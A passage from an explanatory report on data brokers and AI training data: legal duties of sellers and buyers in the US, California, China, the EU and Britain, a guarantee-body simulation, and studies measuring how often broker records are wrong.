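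Credit reporting law protects individuals, so the FTC used its general power over unfair and deceptive practices against Dun & Bradstreet, which sells credit reports on businesses. According to Mondaq, the FTC alleged that the company had no clear and reliable process for fixing errors. The settlement, which became a binding order in April 2022, addressed this allegation. American Banker's *FTC settles with Dun & Bradstreet over business credit reporting errors* reports that the company would have to reinvestigate faulty information after a complaint or delete it. Credit reporting law requires something similar for individuals, but the order binds only one company.

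In September 2025, the FTC announced that Dun & Bradstreet had agreed to a $5.7 million settlement over alleged violations of the order. The settlement is weak evidence about accuracy because, according to the Justice Department, the alleged violations concerned renewal prices, misleading claims about products and poor compliance records, not errors in credit reports.

### The abandoned federal rule

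In August 2023 the director of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau previewed a plan for a general rule that would have reached many more sellers than these cases did. It would have treated companies that sell certain kinds of personal data, such as income, payment history or criminal records, as consumer reporting agencies. It would also have settled when basic identifying details, such as a name, birth date and Social Security number, count as part of a credit report.

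The Bureau formally proposed a rule in December 2024 and withdrew it in May 2025, under new leadership, saying that a rule was not necessary or appropriate at that time. The older test therefore still applies, and it depends largely on whether anyone uses or expects to use the information for decisions such as those about credit, insurance or jobs. A broker that sells the same facts to train a chatbot can plausibly argue that the Act does not cover the sale.

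### What California requires of brokers

California regulates data brokers regardless of what their customers do with the data. The Delete Act of 2023 requires them to register every year and publish figures on the privacy requests they receive. Gueorguieva and colleagues explain that it also created a state platform through which a resident can send one deletion request to every registered broker. Since August 2026, brokers have had to process these requests every 45 days and delete their inferences about the person along with most of the facts they hold. Independent audits will begin in 2028 and recur every three years.

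A later law, SB 361, added the question about generative AI developers that 32 brokers answered yes to. It also requires brokers to state whether they sold data to, or shared it with, foreign actors, governments or law enforcement.

Brokers complied poorly with the earlier rules, and not only those on publishing request figures. Gueorguieva and colleagues examined how 250 brokers handle requests and found that 43% made it impossible for people to use all their privacy rights. They found at least one violation of the state's privacy act at 72% of the brokers.

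The first answers under SB 361 were also unreliable. In March 2026 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, published a list of 33 brokers that had reported sharing data with foreign actors, meaning governments or companies in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. According to EPIC's *The Data Brokers Selling US Data to Foreign Actors, According to California* (2026), seven of the 33 later said that their answers about foreign actors were wrong. Nine of the 33 had also reported dealings with generative AI developers, including two of those seven, Clay Labs and Warmly.

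EPIC adds that other brokers may have made the opposite mistake and denied sales that took place. The answers about AI developers come from the same companies on the same form, so they are not obviously more reliable.

California's rules may reveal who sells data to AI companies, but they do little to make the data accurate. The Delete Act doesn't require brokers to check that their records are correct. Brokers must honour requests to correct information, but the Act doesn't make them report how many they receive. People can complain to the state's privacy agency but generally can't sue. Deletion removes the correct information about a person along with the wrong information.

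### A shared body to vouch for sellers

One third party could check a seller on behalf of all its buyers. In Japan the Data Society Alliance, an industry association, has proposed a Data Credit Guarantee Organization to do this, and a government programme adopted the project in fiscal year 2026. The organization would certify that the seller is who it claims to be and that the data matches the original the seller presented. It would also certify what the buyer may do with the data, and keep a log of these checks. Despite its name, it would not mainly exist to compensate buyers. Different data markets would accept the same certificate.

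Mano and colleagues tested the idea in a simulation of 100 sellers and 200 buyers, with 30% of the sellers fraudulent. They have an interest in the result, since one works for the Alliance and another for a company that runs a data marketplace. A purchase costs 0.4, good data is worth 1 and fraudulent data causes a loss of 2, so a buyer gains 0.6 from a good purchase and loses 2.4 on a bad one. Buyers notice a fraud only 30% of the time, and the fraudulent sellers they exclude sometimes return under a new name.

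The researchers compared direct trade with trade through the guarantee body, which charges buyers 0.05 per purchase and blocks 90% of fraudulent data before the sale. They also removed two of the body's functions in turn. The results are averages over the last 100 of 300 rounds, across 30 runs.

| Arrangement | Buyer's average result per round | Fraudulent share of data bought | Buyers harmed per active fraudulent seller |
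|---|---|---|---|
| No third party | −0.21 | 29.7% | 1.9 |
| Full guarantee body | +0.54 | 0.1% | 1.2 |
| Body without identity checks | +0.48 | 1.0% | 1.1 |
| Body without checks before sale | +0.51 | 1.4% | 3.0 |

In the first row, seven purchases in ten earn 0.6 each and three lose 2.4 each, so the average purchase loses 0.3. Buyers in the model stop trading when they think more than 20% of the data is fraudulent. But they notice fewer than a third of the frauds, so the typical buyer sees a fraud rate of about 9% and keeps buying. On average, 74% of buyers kept buying at a loss. If real data buyers are in the same position, heavy trading is not evidence that the data is good.

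The checks before sale matter mainly because sellers can copy data without limit. When buyers share a blacklist but nobody checks in advance, the few fraudulent sellers not yet listed each attract more customers and harm them all at once.

A second simulation let sellers decide whether to join the body. About 68% of honest sellers did, and the average buyer went from losing 0.29 to gaining 0.39. But honest sellers who stayed out, most of them new, sold almost nothing. When the researchers raised the sellers' fee from 0.05 to 0.2, members earned slightly less than they would have in a market without the body, yet they stayed because they would have lost their customers by leaving. Such a body could therefore overcharge, and Mano and colleagues conclude that someone would have to control its fees. The body also worked poorly when buyers needed it most. When 60% of sellers were fraudulent, only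 23% of honest sellers joined, and buyers still lost money on average.

The simulation is useful for comparing the functions, but the researchers did not calibrate it with real data, so its figures can't predict outcomes in a real market. It also leaves out sellers who pass on wrong records in good faith, because every honest seller in the model sells correct data. The proposed body would not catch such errors either, since it would not guarantee that the content is correct. To check accuracy, buyers would still need a seller or an auditor to trace a sample of records to their origins, as Merrow could.

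### Sellers out of reach, higher prices and sellers that vanish

Opponents of a seller's duty point out that existing accuracy law misses most brokers. In California's 2025 registry, 96% of brokers stated that they were not subject to the Fair Credit Reporting Act. Supporters can reply that this is the brokers' own opinion, which the FTC rejected in TruthFinder's case. They can also argue that a gap in the law is a reason to extend it. Since the Bureau withdrew its proposal, an extension would probably have to come from Congress or the states. Sellers abroad are harder to reach, but the law could hold the first company to import the data responsible for it, as EU product liability law does with importers of defective goods.

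The duty would also raise prices. In the Merrow example the increase is small, but a seller with three customers would have to spread the same $30,000 among them, and some small archives might stop selling. Buyers who don't need accuracy, such as a laboratory that wants forum posts to study how people argue, would pay for it too.

Supporters can limit this burden by applying the duty only to records that a seller presents as fact. Reddit does not claim that its users' posts are true, so it would only have to ensure that the posts it sells are authentic. Brokers might respond by labelling everything "unverified". That would warn buyers, who could pay less, but it would not help someone whom a record wrongly describes as a criminal.

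Credit reporting offers some evidence of what a duty of accuracy would cost sellers. According to The Regulatory Review, critics of the 1970 Act predicted disruption that did not happen. The agencies stopped using unverifiable gossip from neighbours and employers and stayed in business. But they could get easily checked payment records from lenders instead. Much of the data that AI developers buy, such as conversations or expert opinions, has no such substitute.

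The hardest problem is that sellers can disappear. A duty of accuracy is worth little if a broker with few assets can close when claims arrive and its owners can open another the next week. In the simulation's version of this problem, the buyers' average result fell to 0.30 when the guarantee body did not check identities and excluded sellers always returned under a new name.

Before registering a broker, a state could require it to carry insurance or post a bond, which is money deposited to cover later claims. An insurer would have good reason to inspect the broker's sources before covering it, so buyers would gain a check on those sources as well as money to cover their claims. Premiums would raise prices further, and nobody yet has reliable figures for calculating the premiums.

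Even a careful, solvent seller may not know what its customers will do with the data. A list of business addresses that is 95% correct may be good enough for sending catalogues but not for an assistant that directs emergency crews. Credit reporting law deals with this by requiring customers to certify their purpose before they receive a report. But a developer buying data to train a general-purpose model can only certify a purpose so broad that the seller learns almost nothing from it about how accurate the data needs to be.

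## The view that the buyer must verify before use

Supporters of the fourth view think that whoever puts bought data into a model or an index must first check that it is good enough for the job, whatever the seller promised and whatever record came with the file. They reason that the buyer knows how the data will be used. A company that buys an address list, for example, knows whether it will use the list to send catalogues or ambulances.

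Supporters of this view also point to the people harmed by bad data. A patient who asks an assistant about a drug dose has probably never heard of the company that sold the drug database. The wrong dose reaches the patient because the deployer indexed the database when it could have left it out. The deployer is also easier to find than a broker that may have closed by the time anyone complains. A buyer can sometimes detect problems that no seller can, for example by comparing three vendors' files on the same businesses and looking for rows that disagree.

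New York's highest court decided a similar question about cars in 1916, in *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* The wooden spokes of a wheel on Donald MacPherson's Buick crumbled, and he was hurt when the car collapsed. Buick had bought the wheel from another manufacturer, and MacPherson had bought the car from a dealer, so he had no contract with Buick. The court held Buick liable anyway, because a reasonable inspection would have revealed the defect. Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that Buick could not sell the car "without subjecting the component parts to ordinary and simple tests".

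The comparison supports a duty to check but is less helpful on how much checking to require. Buick could put weight on a wheel and see whether it broke. Ordinary and simple tests on data will find duplicates, impossible dates and rows that contradict each other, but an invented record can pass all of them. To learn whether a technician repaired a certain heat pump, someone has to ask the technician or the customer. Most of the disagreement about the buyer's duty concerns this second, expensive kind of check.

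### China's rule on commercial training data

China has the most explicit rule. Its national standard GB/T 45654-2025 has applied since 1 November 2025 to companies that offer generative AI to the public. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the final text in *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). A developer that uses commercial training data must have a legally valid contract for it. If the seller cannot provide commitments about the data's source, quality and safety, with supporting material, the developer may not use the data. The developer must also review the data, the commitments and the supporting material.

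The rule therefore combines parts of three of the four views. The seller makes promises, documents accompany the data, and the buyer has to examine both. But only the buyer has duties under the standard, so a seller that refuses to explain its sources loses the sale without breaking any rule.

Suppose a Chinese developer wants the 48,000 heat pump answers from Calder Data, the invented vendor with the data card. The developer must first take a random sample. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", it may not collect anything from Calder, because the standard treats each data provider as a source. It then needs the contract, Calder's commitments and evidence supporting them, such as the technicians' copyright assignments and the manufacturers' licences. After delivery it must sample the data again, with the same 5% limit, and then filter all of it before training.

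An appendix describes how assessors can check that a developer has done this.

| What assessors examine | Minimum sample | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases of commercial data | 10% of transaction records | Contract, seller's commitments and evidence, and a record of the developer's review |
| Open-source datasets | 10% of datasets | Compliance with the licence, or written authorisation |
| Data the developer collected | 1,000 items | A record of when and where the developer collected each one |
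| Each type of training data (text, images, audio, video), by hand | 4,000 items | At least 96% pass |
| Each type of training data, by software | 10% of the total | At least 98% pass |

Every purchase in the sample has to meet the requirement, so a developer fails if one contract is missing. The content tests are looser and allow up to 160 texts in a sample of 4,000 to contain prohibited material. These tests also measure the whole collection, so a developer could accept data from several vendors, each with just under 5% prohibited material, and then fail on the combined data unless its filters removed enough.

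The percentages mainly measure whether content is forbidden, not whether it is true. The standard defines illegal and unhealthy information mainly through 29 types of risk, including incitement to subvert the state, discrimination, copyright infringement and breaches of privacy. Only one refers directly to false information, and it covers information that is "false and harmful". General inaccuracy is in a separate category, for services such as medical or financial information. If Calder's technicians invented 500 answers about heat pumps, all of them would probably pass.

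The standard covers accuracy more fully for annotation, its term for labeling data or writing examples for training. The developer must train and test the annotators, and no one may review an item they produced. Someone must check a sample of every batch by hand, and annotators must redo the whole batch if the sample contains inaccurate content. A rule like this might have caught much of the gibberish that Scale AI's contractors submitted, provided the reviewers knew the subject.

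Most of this predates the 2025 standard. *生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (TC260-003), a 2024 technical document from TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, already contained the rule on commercial data and the same pass rates. In a note to its translation, CSET observes that some of the listed risks, such as copyright infringement, are familiar in other countries, while others are specific to the tightly censored Chinese internet. This helps explain the tests, since the authorities mainly want to control what a chatbot tells the public.

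GB/T marks a recommended standard, so it is not law. The binding rules are in the Interim Measures of 2023, which require providers of public generative AI services to use data from lawful sources and to take effective steps to improve its accuracy. Services that can influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and file with the authorities. Companies have a strong practical reason to follow the standard because it supports that filing process. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek helped to draft it, so the drafters presumably thought that large companies could comply. CSET still doubts that the stricter measures are enforceable, given fierce competition in China and how quickly companies release new models.

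### The 2026 police inspections

On 6 December 2026 the cybersecurity bureau of China's Ministry of Public Security published the results of a year of inspections of registered AI models and services. Inspectors found faults in how more than 60% of the companies they checked had obtained, labelled or used their training data, according to *公安部网安局通报 2026 年 AI 大模型监督检查情况* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site IT之家 (IT Home). At one leading developer, suppliers alone managed the qualifications and training of outsourced annotators, and the developer knew nothing about either.

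The bureau did not disclose how many companies it had inspected. Faisal (2026), in *China's Police Found Training-Data Problems at Over 60% of the AI Firms*, credits Bloomberg with the first report in English and says the bureau named no companies and announced no penalties. China's registers listed 1,245 generative AI services and 955 applications at the end of October, but one company can have several entries. The Beijing newspaper 北京日报 reports in *公安部：发现整改百万余个网络安全隐患* (2026) that police had tested more than 1,500 AI applications by July, but it does not connect those tests with the inspections. The 60% with training-data problems could therefore be a few dozen companies or several hundred.

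The figure would be hard to interpret even with a total. The bureau did not explain how local police chose the companies, and they may have gone first to those they already suspected. A missing signature and a stolen database could both count as a problem. There is also no separate figure for bought data. The police acted under the ministry's own inspection regulation, so 60% may not be the rate at which companies failed GB/T 45654.

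The annotator case is more informative than the percentage. The standard makes developers responsible for training and assessing annotators, but a leading company had left this entirely to its suppliers. The Scale project in the United States had a similar gap.

The bureau said the most common false appearance of compliance is security equipment that nobody uses and rules that nobody carries out. It warned that if a company cannot prove it carried out a rule, the rule is useless in an inspection and may even count as evidence of bad management. It recommended that companies control riskier outside data sources more strictly and keep records that let an inspector trace where data came from and explain its use.

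China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, has been running a separate campaign since April 2026. Its targets include training data that infringes copyright, privacy or consent rules, according to The Next Web's *China launches months-long campaign against AI misuse targeting deepfakes, fraud, and disinformation* (2026). In the first stage, officials dealt with more than 14,000 AI products and removed nine unlawful open-source datasets, according to the regulator's own account, 网信中国's *中央网信办专项行动* (2026). The regulator also reports that DeepSeek built software into its data collection to detect anomalies that could be malicious samples. Judging by these counts, officials mostly act against finished products, which are easier to find than the data behind them.

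### Duties in Europe and the United States

No single rule covers everyone who buys data for AI. The EU regulates developers of high-risk systems, and New York and Colorado regulate insurers. Security agencies in the United States and allied countries published joint advice in 2025, and Britain has a code of practice that became a European standard, ETSI EN 304 223.

| Text | Who should check | What they should check | Does it bind? |
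|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 10 | Developers of high-risk systems | Origin, errors, gaps and bias in data for training and testing | Yes, from 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| New York circular letter, 2024 | Insurers | Whether outside data is a sound basis for pricing and does not discriminate unfairly | The letter interprets laws that already bind insurers |
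| Colorado Regulation 10-1-1 | Life, car and health insurers | Which outside sources they use, and whether the results discriminate unfairly | Yes |
| Joint guidance on AI data security, 2025 | Organisations that build or run AI systems | Whether data is malicious or inaccurate, and whether anyone has altered it | No |
| UK code and ETSI EN 304 223 | Developers and operators of AI systems | Where data came from, and whether suppliers' components are secure | No, unless a contract or law adopts them |

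Article 10 of the AI Act comes closest to a general duty to check that data is true. It applies to systems such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit. Their developers must know where the data came from and, if it is personal, why it was first collected, and they must look for biases and gaps. The data must be relevant, representative and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors" for the system's purpose. Developers who break the rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies.

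Suppose a company buys 300,000 CVs to train a recruitment tool. The vendor can tell it that the CVs came from a jobs website, but only the company knows that the tool will rank nurses in Poland. The company would have to check whether the collection includes enough nurses and enough Polish applicants, and whether people over 50 are missing. The need for such checks is the strongest part of the case for the buyer's duty, because even a seller with perfect records could not do them for every customer.

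The Act lets a developer rely on outside firms to certify data instead of doing all the checking itself. But much of the market falls outside the article, including developers of general-purpose models, who do not have to meet its quality standard. It is also unclear how far a company that builds a recruitment tool on someone else's general-purpose model must look into that model's original training data, which it has probably never seen.

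The EU postponed the original start date of 2 August 2026 because the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late. Until December 2027, a European company that buys data for a high-risk system can use the article as a guide to what regulators will expect, but its actual obligations come from general privacy and product liability law.

Insurers have had more practice with bought data, such as credit scores, purchasing habits and court records, which they use to decide whom to cover and at what price. In 2019 New York's Department of Financial Services told life insurers that they could not rely on a vendor's claim that its product does not discriminate, and a letter of July 2024 extended its guidance to other kinds of insurance. An insurer remains responsible for the outside data and tools it uses, even if the vendor keeps its methods secret. The department expects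 insurers to seek audit rights in their contracts where appropriate, to report incorrect information to the vendor, and to remove it from their own systems. That last step addresses the fault in TransUnion's eviction reports, where corrections at the source never reached the landlords.

A 2021 Colorado law forbids insurers to use outside data in ways that discriminate unfairly. Regulation 10-1-1, which implements the law, requires insurers to keep an up-to-date inventory of every outside source, document how they choose vendors and report to the state each year. The state applied the regulation to life insurers in 2023 and extended it to car and health insurers in 2025. An inventory, like an AI bill of materials, helps a company trace the effects of a vendor's fault.

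These rules have limits as a model for AI. They concern discrimination much more than accuracy, and a file can be inaccurate without being discriminatory. They also work because insurance was already a licensed business with a regulator that could demand documents. No such regulator oversees the companies that build general-purpose models.

The joint guidance of May 2025, issued by the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the FBI and their counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and Britain, deals mainly with poisoned data. The agencies advise users to verify, as far as possible, that a dataset contains no malicious or inaccurate material before taking it in. They also advise users to sign the dataset when it arrives and to consider asking vendors to certify that they know of no compromised data in it. Like any warranty limited to the seller's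 knowledge, such a certificate would not cover problems the seller has missed.

The British code, published in January 2025, divides the work between developers and the organisations that operate AI systems. Developers should document where training data came from, including the web address and date of scraped material. The code's reason is that developers usually discover poisoning after training, if at all, and can then use the record to check whether they took in the affected pages. An operator may use a poorly documented component if it records a justification, such as the lack of any other supplier, and assesses the risk. The Chinese rule is stricter, because a developer without the seller's evidence may not use the data.

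Outside China, the binding duties depend on what the finished system does, and none applies to the purchase itself. A developer that buys a broker's file for a general-purpose chatbot may have no specific duty to check whether the file is accurate.

### Small buyers, empty paperwork and secret sources

Critics of the buyer's duty object first to its cost. At one minute per text, a person could read the 4,000 texts that Chinese assessors sample in about 67 hours. Even a small company could afford that, but reading the texts reveals only prohibited content. Tracing each one to its source, at half an hour per text, would take 2,000 hours, or roughly a year's work. The cost per sample would be the same for a start-up with one vendor and a laboratory with a hundred, but the laboratory could spread it over far more customers.

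Small buyers also have less power to get answers. A vendor may open its files to a laboratory that spends $10 million a year and ignore a company that spends $10,000. Verification is even harder for those who never receive the training data. The Chinese police bureau found that many companies thought they had no registration duties of their own if they used another company's registered model. It held instead that anyone who offers a service to the public must register and assess it. A company that uses another's model can test the service's answers and check whatever it puts in its own index, but it cannot inspect the data that trained the model.

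A buyer's duty also brings back the duplication in the example of Merrow Data, the invented broker, where twenty buyers would each pay to trace the same records. Defenders of the duty can answer that a buyer need not repeat work already done well. The buyer could ask for the results of Merrow's own check, confirm a few, and spend the rest of its effort checking whether the file suits its purpose. But this depends on sellers doing the check, so the buyer's duty works best alongside the seller's.

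The objection about paper compliance is the most damaging because the Chinese evidence directly supports it. An assessor examining Calder's sale would look for a contract, a set of commitments with evidence, and a record that the developer reviewed them. All three can exist even when 500 of the answers are invented. The review may have consisted only of opening the file and ticking a box. Stricter paperwork rules would not necessarily help, since a vendor willing to invent answers can also invent supporting material.

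The bureau's demand for proof that a company carried out its rules is a partial remedy, and its value depends on the kind of proof. An entry that reads "Reviewed on 4 March, no issues" doesn't prove that a review took place. A useful entry would list the 50 answers the reviewer chose, the technicians they contacted, what each one confirmed and what the developer did about any who did not reply. An inspector could then telephone five of those technicians to check that the review happened. Companies would have to keep the technicians' contact details, which creates a privacy risk.

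Sellers' confidentiality can prevent even an honest buyer from checking. A broker may have promised its suppliers not to name them, or fear that a customer who learns their names will buy from them directly. Under the Chinese rule, the developer must then do without the data. That protects users and encourages sellers to get permission from their suppliers in advance. But it also excludes an old archive with sound contents if its owner has lost the paperwork, and it gives a dishonest seller a reason to fake evidence.

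A less drastic solution is an independent auditor who sees the sources, keeps them secret and tells the buyer what share of a sample was correct. New York's insurance guidance allows such reports in place of an insurer's own audit. The auditor must choose the sample, because a seller could leave out its worst records. An auditor who depends on the seller for repeat business also has a reason to be lenient.

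Verifying records about people can be intrusive. To test a broker's claim that 500 people have diabetes, someone would have to contact them and ask. Many would learn for the first time that a company was selling information about their health. Before checking whether the claim is true, a buyer should probably ask where the seller got it and whether the people consented, since without consent the buyer may have no right to use it.

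A duty to check can also weaken the buyer's position against the seller, because of UNCITRAL's bracketed provision on defects that a buyer could not have missed. If the law required buyers to inspect data before signing, sellers could argue that the provision covered almost any defect. But a duty would remove the advantage buyers now gain by not looking. Lawmakers could avoid weakening the buyer's position by stating that the check protects the public and does not excuse the seller.

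### Checks that grow with the stakes

Defenders of the buyer's duty answer most of these objections by making the amount of checking depend on the harm bad data could do. Cardozo reached the same conclusion about cars in 1916, when he wrote that the obligation to inspect must vary with the nature of the thing.

For example, on the Merrow figures, the file has a 10% chance of being bad and tracing has an 80% chance of revealing a bad file. Spending $50,000 on tracing therefore saves the buyer an average of 8% of what a bad file would cost. Suppose the buyer could also compare the file with the official company register for $2,000. This would catch a bad file 30% of the time, saving an average of 3%, and tracing would find every fault that the register reveals.

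| Use of the file | Loss if the file is bad | Saved by the register check | Saved by tracing | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posting catalogues | $20,000 | $600 | $1,600 | No check |
| Assistant for sales staff | $200,000 | $6,000 | $16,000 | Register check |
| Assistant that recommends loans | $2 million | $60,000 | $160,000 | Tracing |

Tracing becomes the better choice once the possible loss exceeds $960,000. A small company with a low-risk product would therefore have little to do. The cost objection would apply mainly to small companies with dangerous products, which arguably should not be launched unchecked.

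The table also shows why defenders want a legal duty rather than leave the decision to buyers. Suppose the lender would bear only $400,000 of the $2 million loss, and the small businesses it wrongly refused would bear the rest. Tracing the records would then save the lender $32,000 but cost it $50,000, so a lender that counted only its own loss would do just the register check. It would trace the records only if the law required it to or made it pay the businesses.

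A buyer that rates the stakes of its own use will be tempted to rate them too low. The EU AI Act avoids this by listing high-risk uses, although a list can miss new ones, and companies can dispute whether it covers their product. The stakes are harder to rate for general-purpose models, because their developers sell to banks, hospitals and schoolchildren at once. The developer could check for problems that would be harmful in almost any use, such as poisoned records, stolen material and invented experts, and leave the deployer to check accuracy for its own purpose. But a deployer can only test the model's answers, and by then the bad records may be impossible to identify.

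Stakes also depend on how few records it takes to cause harm. An attacker who wants to change a model's behaviour would choose a source that nobody examines, which may be a cheap set of forum posts. A buyer that scales its accuracy checks to the stakes should therefore still screen every source for tampering.

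## How often broker data is wrong

The 10% chance that Merrow Data's file was seriously wrong is an invented figure. Nobody knows the real figure for broker data, and the four views depend heavily on it. If errors are rare, a buyer can pay a lower price and absorb an occasional loss, as the contractual view recommends. If they are common and hard to detect, neither side can price them, and the case for a legal duty is much stronger.

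### Placeholder values in insurance leads

When someone fills in an online form for a health insurance quote, the website often sells the answers to insurance agents as a "lead". For *Understanding Data Collection, Brokerage, and Spam in the Lead Marketing Ecosystem*, Vekaria, Demir and colleagues (2026) invented 105 people, each with an address, email account and phone number, and entered each person's details on a different one of these websites. They also signed up as buyers with three lead sellers, none of which asked them to prove they were a legitimate business.

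| Seller | Leads bought | Total price | Heights and weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuoteWizard | 92 | $515 | About 80% of leads gave 65 inches and 175 pounds |
| NextGen Leads | 104 | $292.88 | Varied naturally |
| Aged Lead Store | 200 | $300 | Every lead gave 69 inches and 170 pounds |

These purchases add up to 396 leads, the total the researchers use in their results, though they give 392 when describing their method.

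QuoteWizard's form never asks for height or weight. The researchers paid $4 to buy back a seeded record, the lead of a person they had invented, so they knew what it should contain. Everything was correct except the height and weight, which were again 65 inches and 175 pounds instead of the 70 inches and 165 pounds the researchers had given their invented people. An agent who calculated body mass index from the lead would get about 29, just under the threshold for obesity, instead of about 24, which is in the healthy range.

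For the other leads, the researchers had no true values to compare. The evidence of error is the repetition, since about 74 customers cannot all have had the same height and weight. Vekaria and colleagues call this a deliberate choice by QuoteWizard. It may be, but a default setting left in by oversight would produce the same rows.

A placeholder is a value that fills a field when nobody knows the answer. Unlike an ordinary mistake, it isn't based on any observation, and it isn't deliberate fraud if the seller never meant anyone to believe it. Each row looks plausible alone, so a buyer who checks one lead at a time will probably miss the problem, though sorting the column reveals it at once. Some placeholders are true by luck, since Aged Lead Store marked all 200 of its people "MARRIED" and many presumably were.

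Other fields were misleading in less obvious ways. QuoteWizard asks for income as a range but sells only the top of the range, which can overstate people's income. In the 304 leads from the other two sellers, the field for medical conditions was always empty. That could mean that the customers were healthy, that nobody had asked them or that someone had deleted the answers, so a system that treats a blank as "no conditions" could be wrong.

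QuoteWizard's leads cost about $5.60 each and NextGen's about $2.80, yet NextGen's were the ones with believable heights. This is some evidence against the idea that paying more gets a buyer better records, though three sellers are too few to establish a pattern. Lead prices mostly reflect how fresh a lead is and how many agents receive it.

### Advertising profiles compared with chance

Advertisers buy "audiences", lists of web browsers that a broker has labelled with a trait such as "male" or "interested in travel". Brokers mostly infer these labels from the sites a browser has visited. *How Effective Is Third-Party Consumer Profiling And Audience Delivery* (Neumann, Tucker and Whitfield, 2019) tested more than 90 audiences from 19 brokers. Two of its three tests compared the labels with what survey panel members had said about themselves.

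| Label | Brokers tested | Average share of labels that were right | Share of the population with the trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 14 | 42.3% | 50% |
| Male, aged 25–54 | 11 | 24.4% | 26.5% |
| Aged 18–24 | 6 | 10.7% | 10% |
| Aged 25–34 | 9 | 25.7% | 18% |
| Aged 35–44 | 10 | 32.0% | 18% |
| Interested in sport | 14 | 87.4% | 67% |
| Interested in fitness | 8 | 82.1% | 48% |
| Interested in travel | 16 | 72.8% | 56% |

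The last column is roughly what an advertiser would get by choosing people at random. On average, the brokers' "male" label was right less often than a coin toss would be, with accuracy ranging from 25.7% for the worst broker to 62.7% for the best. Shared devices explain part of the error. The label was right 37.2% of the time in households with children and 51.4% in households without them.

The comparison with chance is only approximate, despite the decimals. It uses figures for the general population, so if the survey panel had more women than men, random choice would also have found men less than 50% of the time. The interest labels were easy to get right, because anyone who played, watched or read about any sport counted as interested in sport. The 48% for fitness is the share of Australians who exercise enough to benefit their health, not the share who want to read about fitness.

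In the remaining test, the researchers ran a charity advertising campaign in Australia through six ad-buying platforms, which could choose their own data and websites. On average, 59% of the adverts reached men aged 25–54, more than twice the rate expected by chance. The researchers could not fully explain why the platforms did so much better than the brokers' labels alone.

The fieldwork dates from 2016, but Neumann told The Record, for *'Junk inferences' by data brokers are a problem for consumers*, that many brokers' profiles were no better in 2024. Sapiezynski (2024) summarises five field tests of 15 brokers, in which people with higher incomes or in affluent areas were more likely to have a profile and more likely to have an accurate one.

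*Auditing Offline Data Brokers via Facebook's Advertising Platform* (Venkatadri, Sapiezynski and colleagues, 2019) checked brokers' labels by asking the people they described. Facebook then let advertisers choose their audience by these labels, so the researchers ran a separate advert for each of 507 labels. Anyone who saw an advert must have had its label. A browser extension recorded the adverts, and 183 American volunteers rated the accuracy of labels they had been given, 1,432 in all.

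The volunteers called 40.5% of the broker labels "not at all accurate" and almost the same share completely accurate. For Facebook's own labels, 25.3% were wholly inaccurate. Among the broker labels, those about purchases did best, with 26.1% wholly inaccurate, perhaps because loyalty cards record purchases directly. Labels about the size or industry of a person's employer (66.7%), cars (60.7%) and investments (56%) did worst, though the employer and investment figures each rest on 50 answers or fewer. One unemployed student was labeled a top executive. Outdated data was a minor cause, since the volunteers thought only about 24% of the faulty labels had once been right.

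These figures may slightly overstate the brokers' errors, because Facebook could have matched a label to the wrong account. The volunteers were also younger on average than the population, and people can misjudge their own net worth.

Californians can ask data brokers for the records held on them. For *Consumer Beware! Exploring Data Brokers' CCPA Compliance*, van Kempen, Bagayatkar and colleagues (2025) sent one researcher's requests to every broker on the state's registry, which had 543 entries. They analysed 454 after removing duplicates and brokers they could not reach properly. Of these, 195 never replied and only 22 sent any data, some of which just repeated what the researcher had entered in the request.

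Two brokers wrongly inferred that the researcher was Hispanic or spoke Spanish, and some profiles gave several age ranges for the same person. Another company sent the researcher their housemate's insurance record, including seven of the eight characters of the housemate's driving licence number. The policy listed the researcher as a person it did not cover, so the connection was real, but the company disclosed too much. The study shows how hard it is for people to see their records, but it had only one subject and too few replies to give an error rate.

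### Birth dates and house prices

Birth dates and sale prices are better tests of broker data than an interest in travel, because they can be checked against documents. For *Measuring Biases in a Data Broker's Coverage*, Kaplan, Mislove and Sapieżyński (2022) paid the credit bureau Experian $517.94 to add ages to the names and addresses of about 35,700 registered voters in North Carolina. They then compared those ages with the voter roll, where a false entry can be a crime.

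Experian found no reliable match for 18% of white voters and 27% of Hispanic voters. For another 17% and 23%, respectively, it gave an age that was wrong by more than a year. Among matched voters, the age was therefore wrong for roughly one in five white voters and almost one in three Hispanic voters. The service was for marketing, not credit decisions, and Experian closed it in April 2021. Birth dates don't change, so outdated information is unlikely to explain these errors.

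Property records are much more accurate, but their errors are harder to notice. Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Errors in Big Data*, compared data from two large property brokers, ATTOM and Cotality, with the public records of about 153,000 single-family home sales from 2018 to 2021 in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago. Each broker's price was more than 5% off in about 1.5% of matched sales. Each broker's file had no match for 12% to 15% of the county's sales, mostly because the broker had misclassified the sale or left it out.

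Most of the wrong prices were exact fractions or multiples of the right ones. One broker confirmed that it may calculate a price from the tax paid on the sale when a county does not supply one. In Cook County, 75 municipalities set their own rates for this tax. Suppose a house sells for $300,000 in a town that charges 0.5%, so the tax is $1,500. A broker that applies a neighbouring town's rate of 0.75% will record a price of $200,000, two-thirds of the true one. Two-thirds was by far the most common ratio in ATTOM's errors.

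The two brokers usually made the same mistake about the same sale. This weakens one of a buyer's easiest checks, which is comparing several vendors' files for rows that disagree. Overall statistics don't help much either, because the median prices were close, at $270,000 in the county's records, $275,000 in ATTOM's and $280,000 in Cotality's.

A warranty might not have caught the problem either. ATTOM's file as a whole would have met a promise that no more than 2% of sampled prices would be wrong, but its error rate was 3.7% for 2020 sales and 0.16% for 2021 sales. The wrong 2020 prices were off by about $200,000 on average. A buyer who tested only the newest records would have greatly underestimated the error rate in the rest.

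### How brokers defend their data

Jordan Abbott, chief privacy officer of the broker Acxiom, told The Record that the company wants to be as accurate as possible but that its inferences are "informed guesses". He worries more about errors in health and financial decisions than in advertising, and hopes wrong guesses do not lead anyone to lose benefits or credit.

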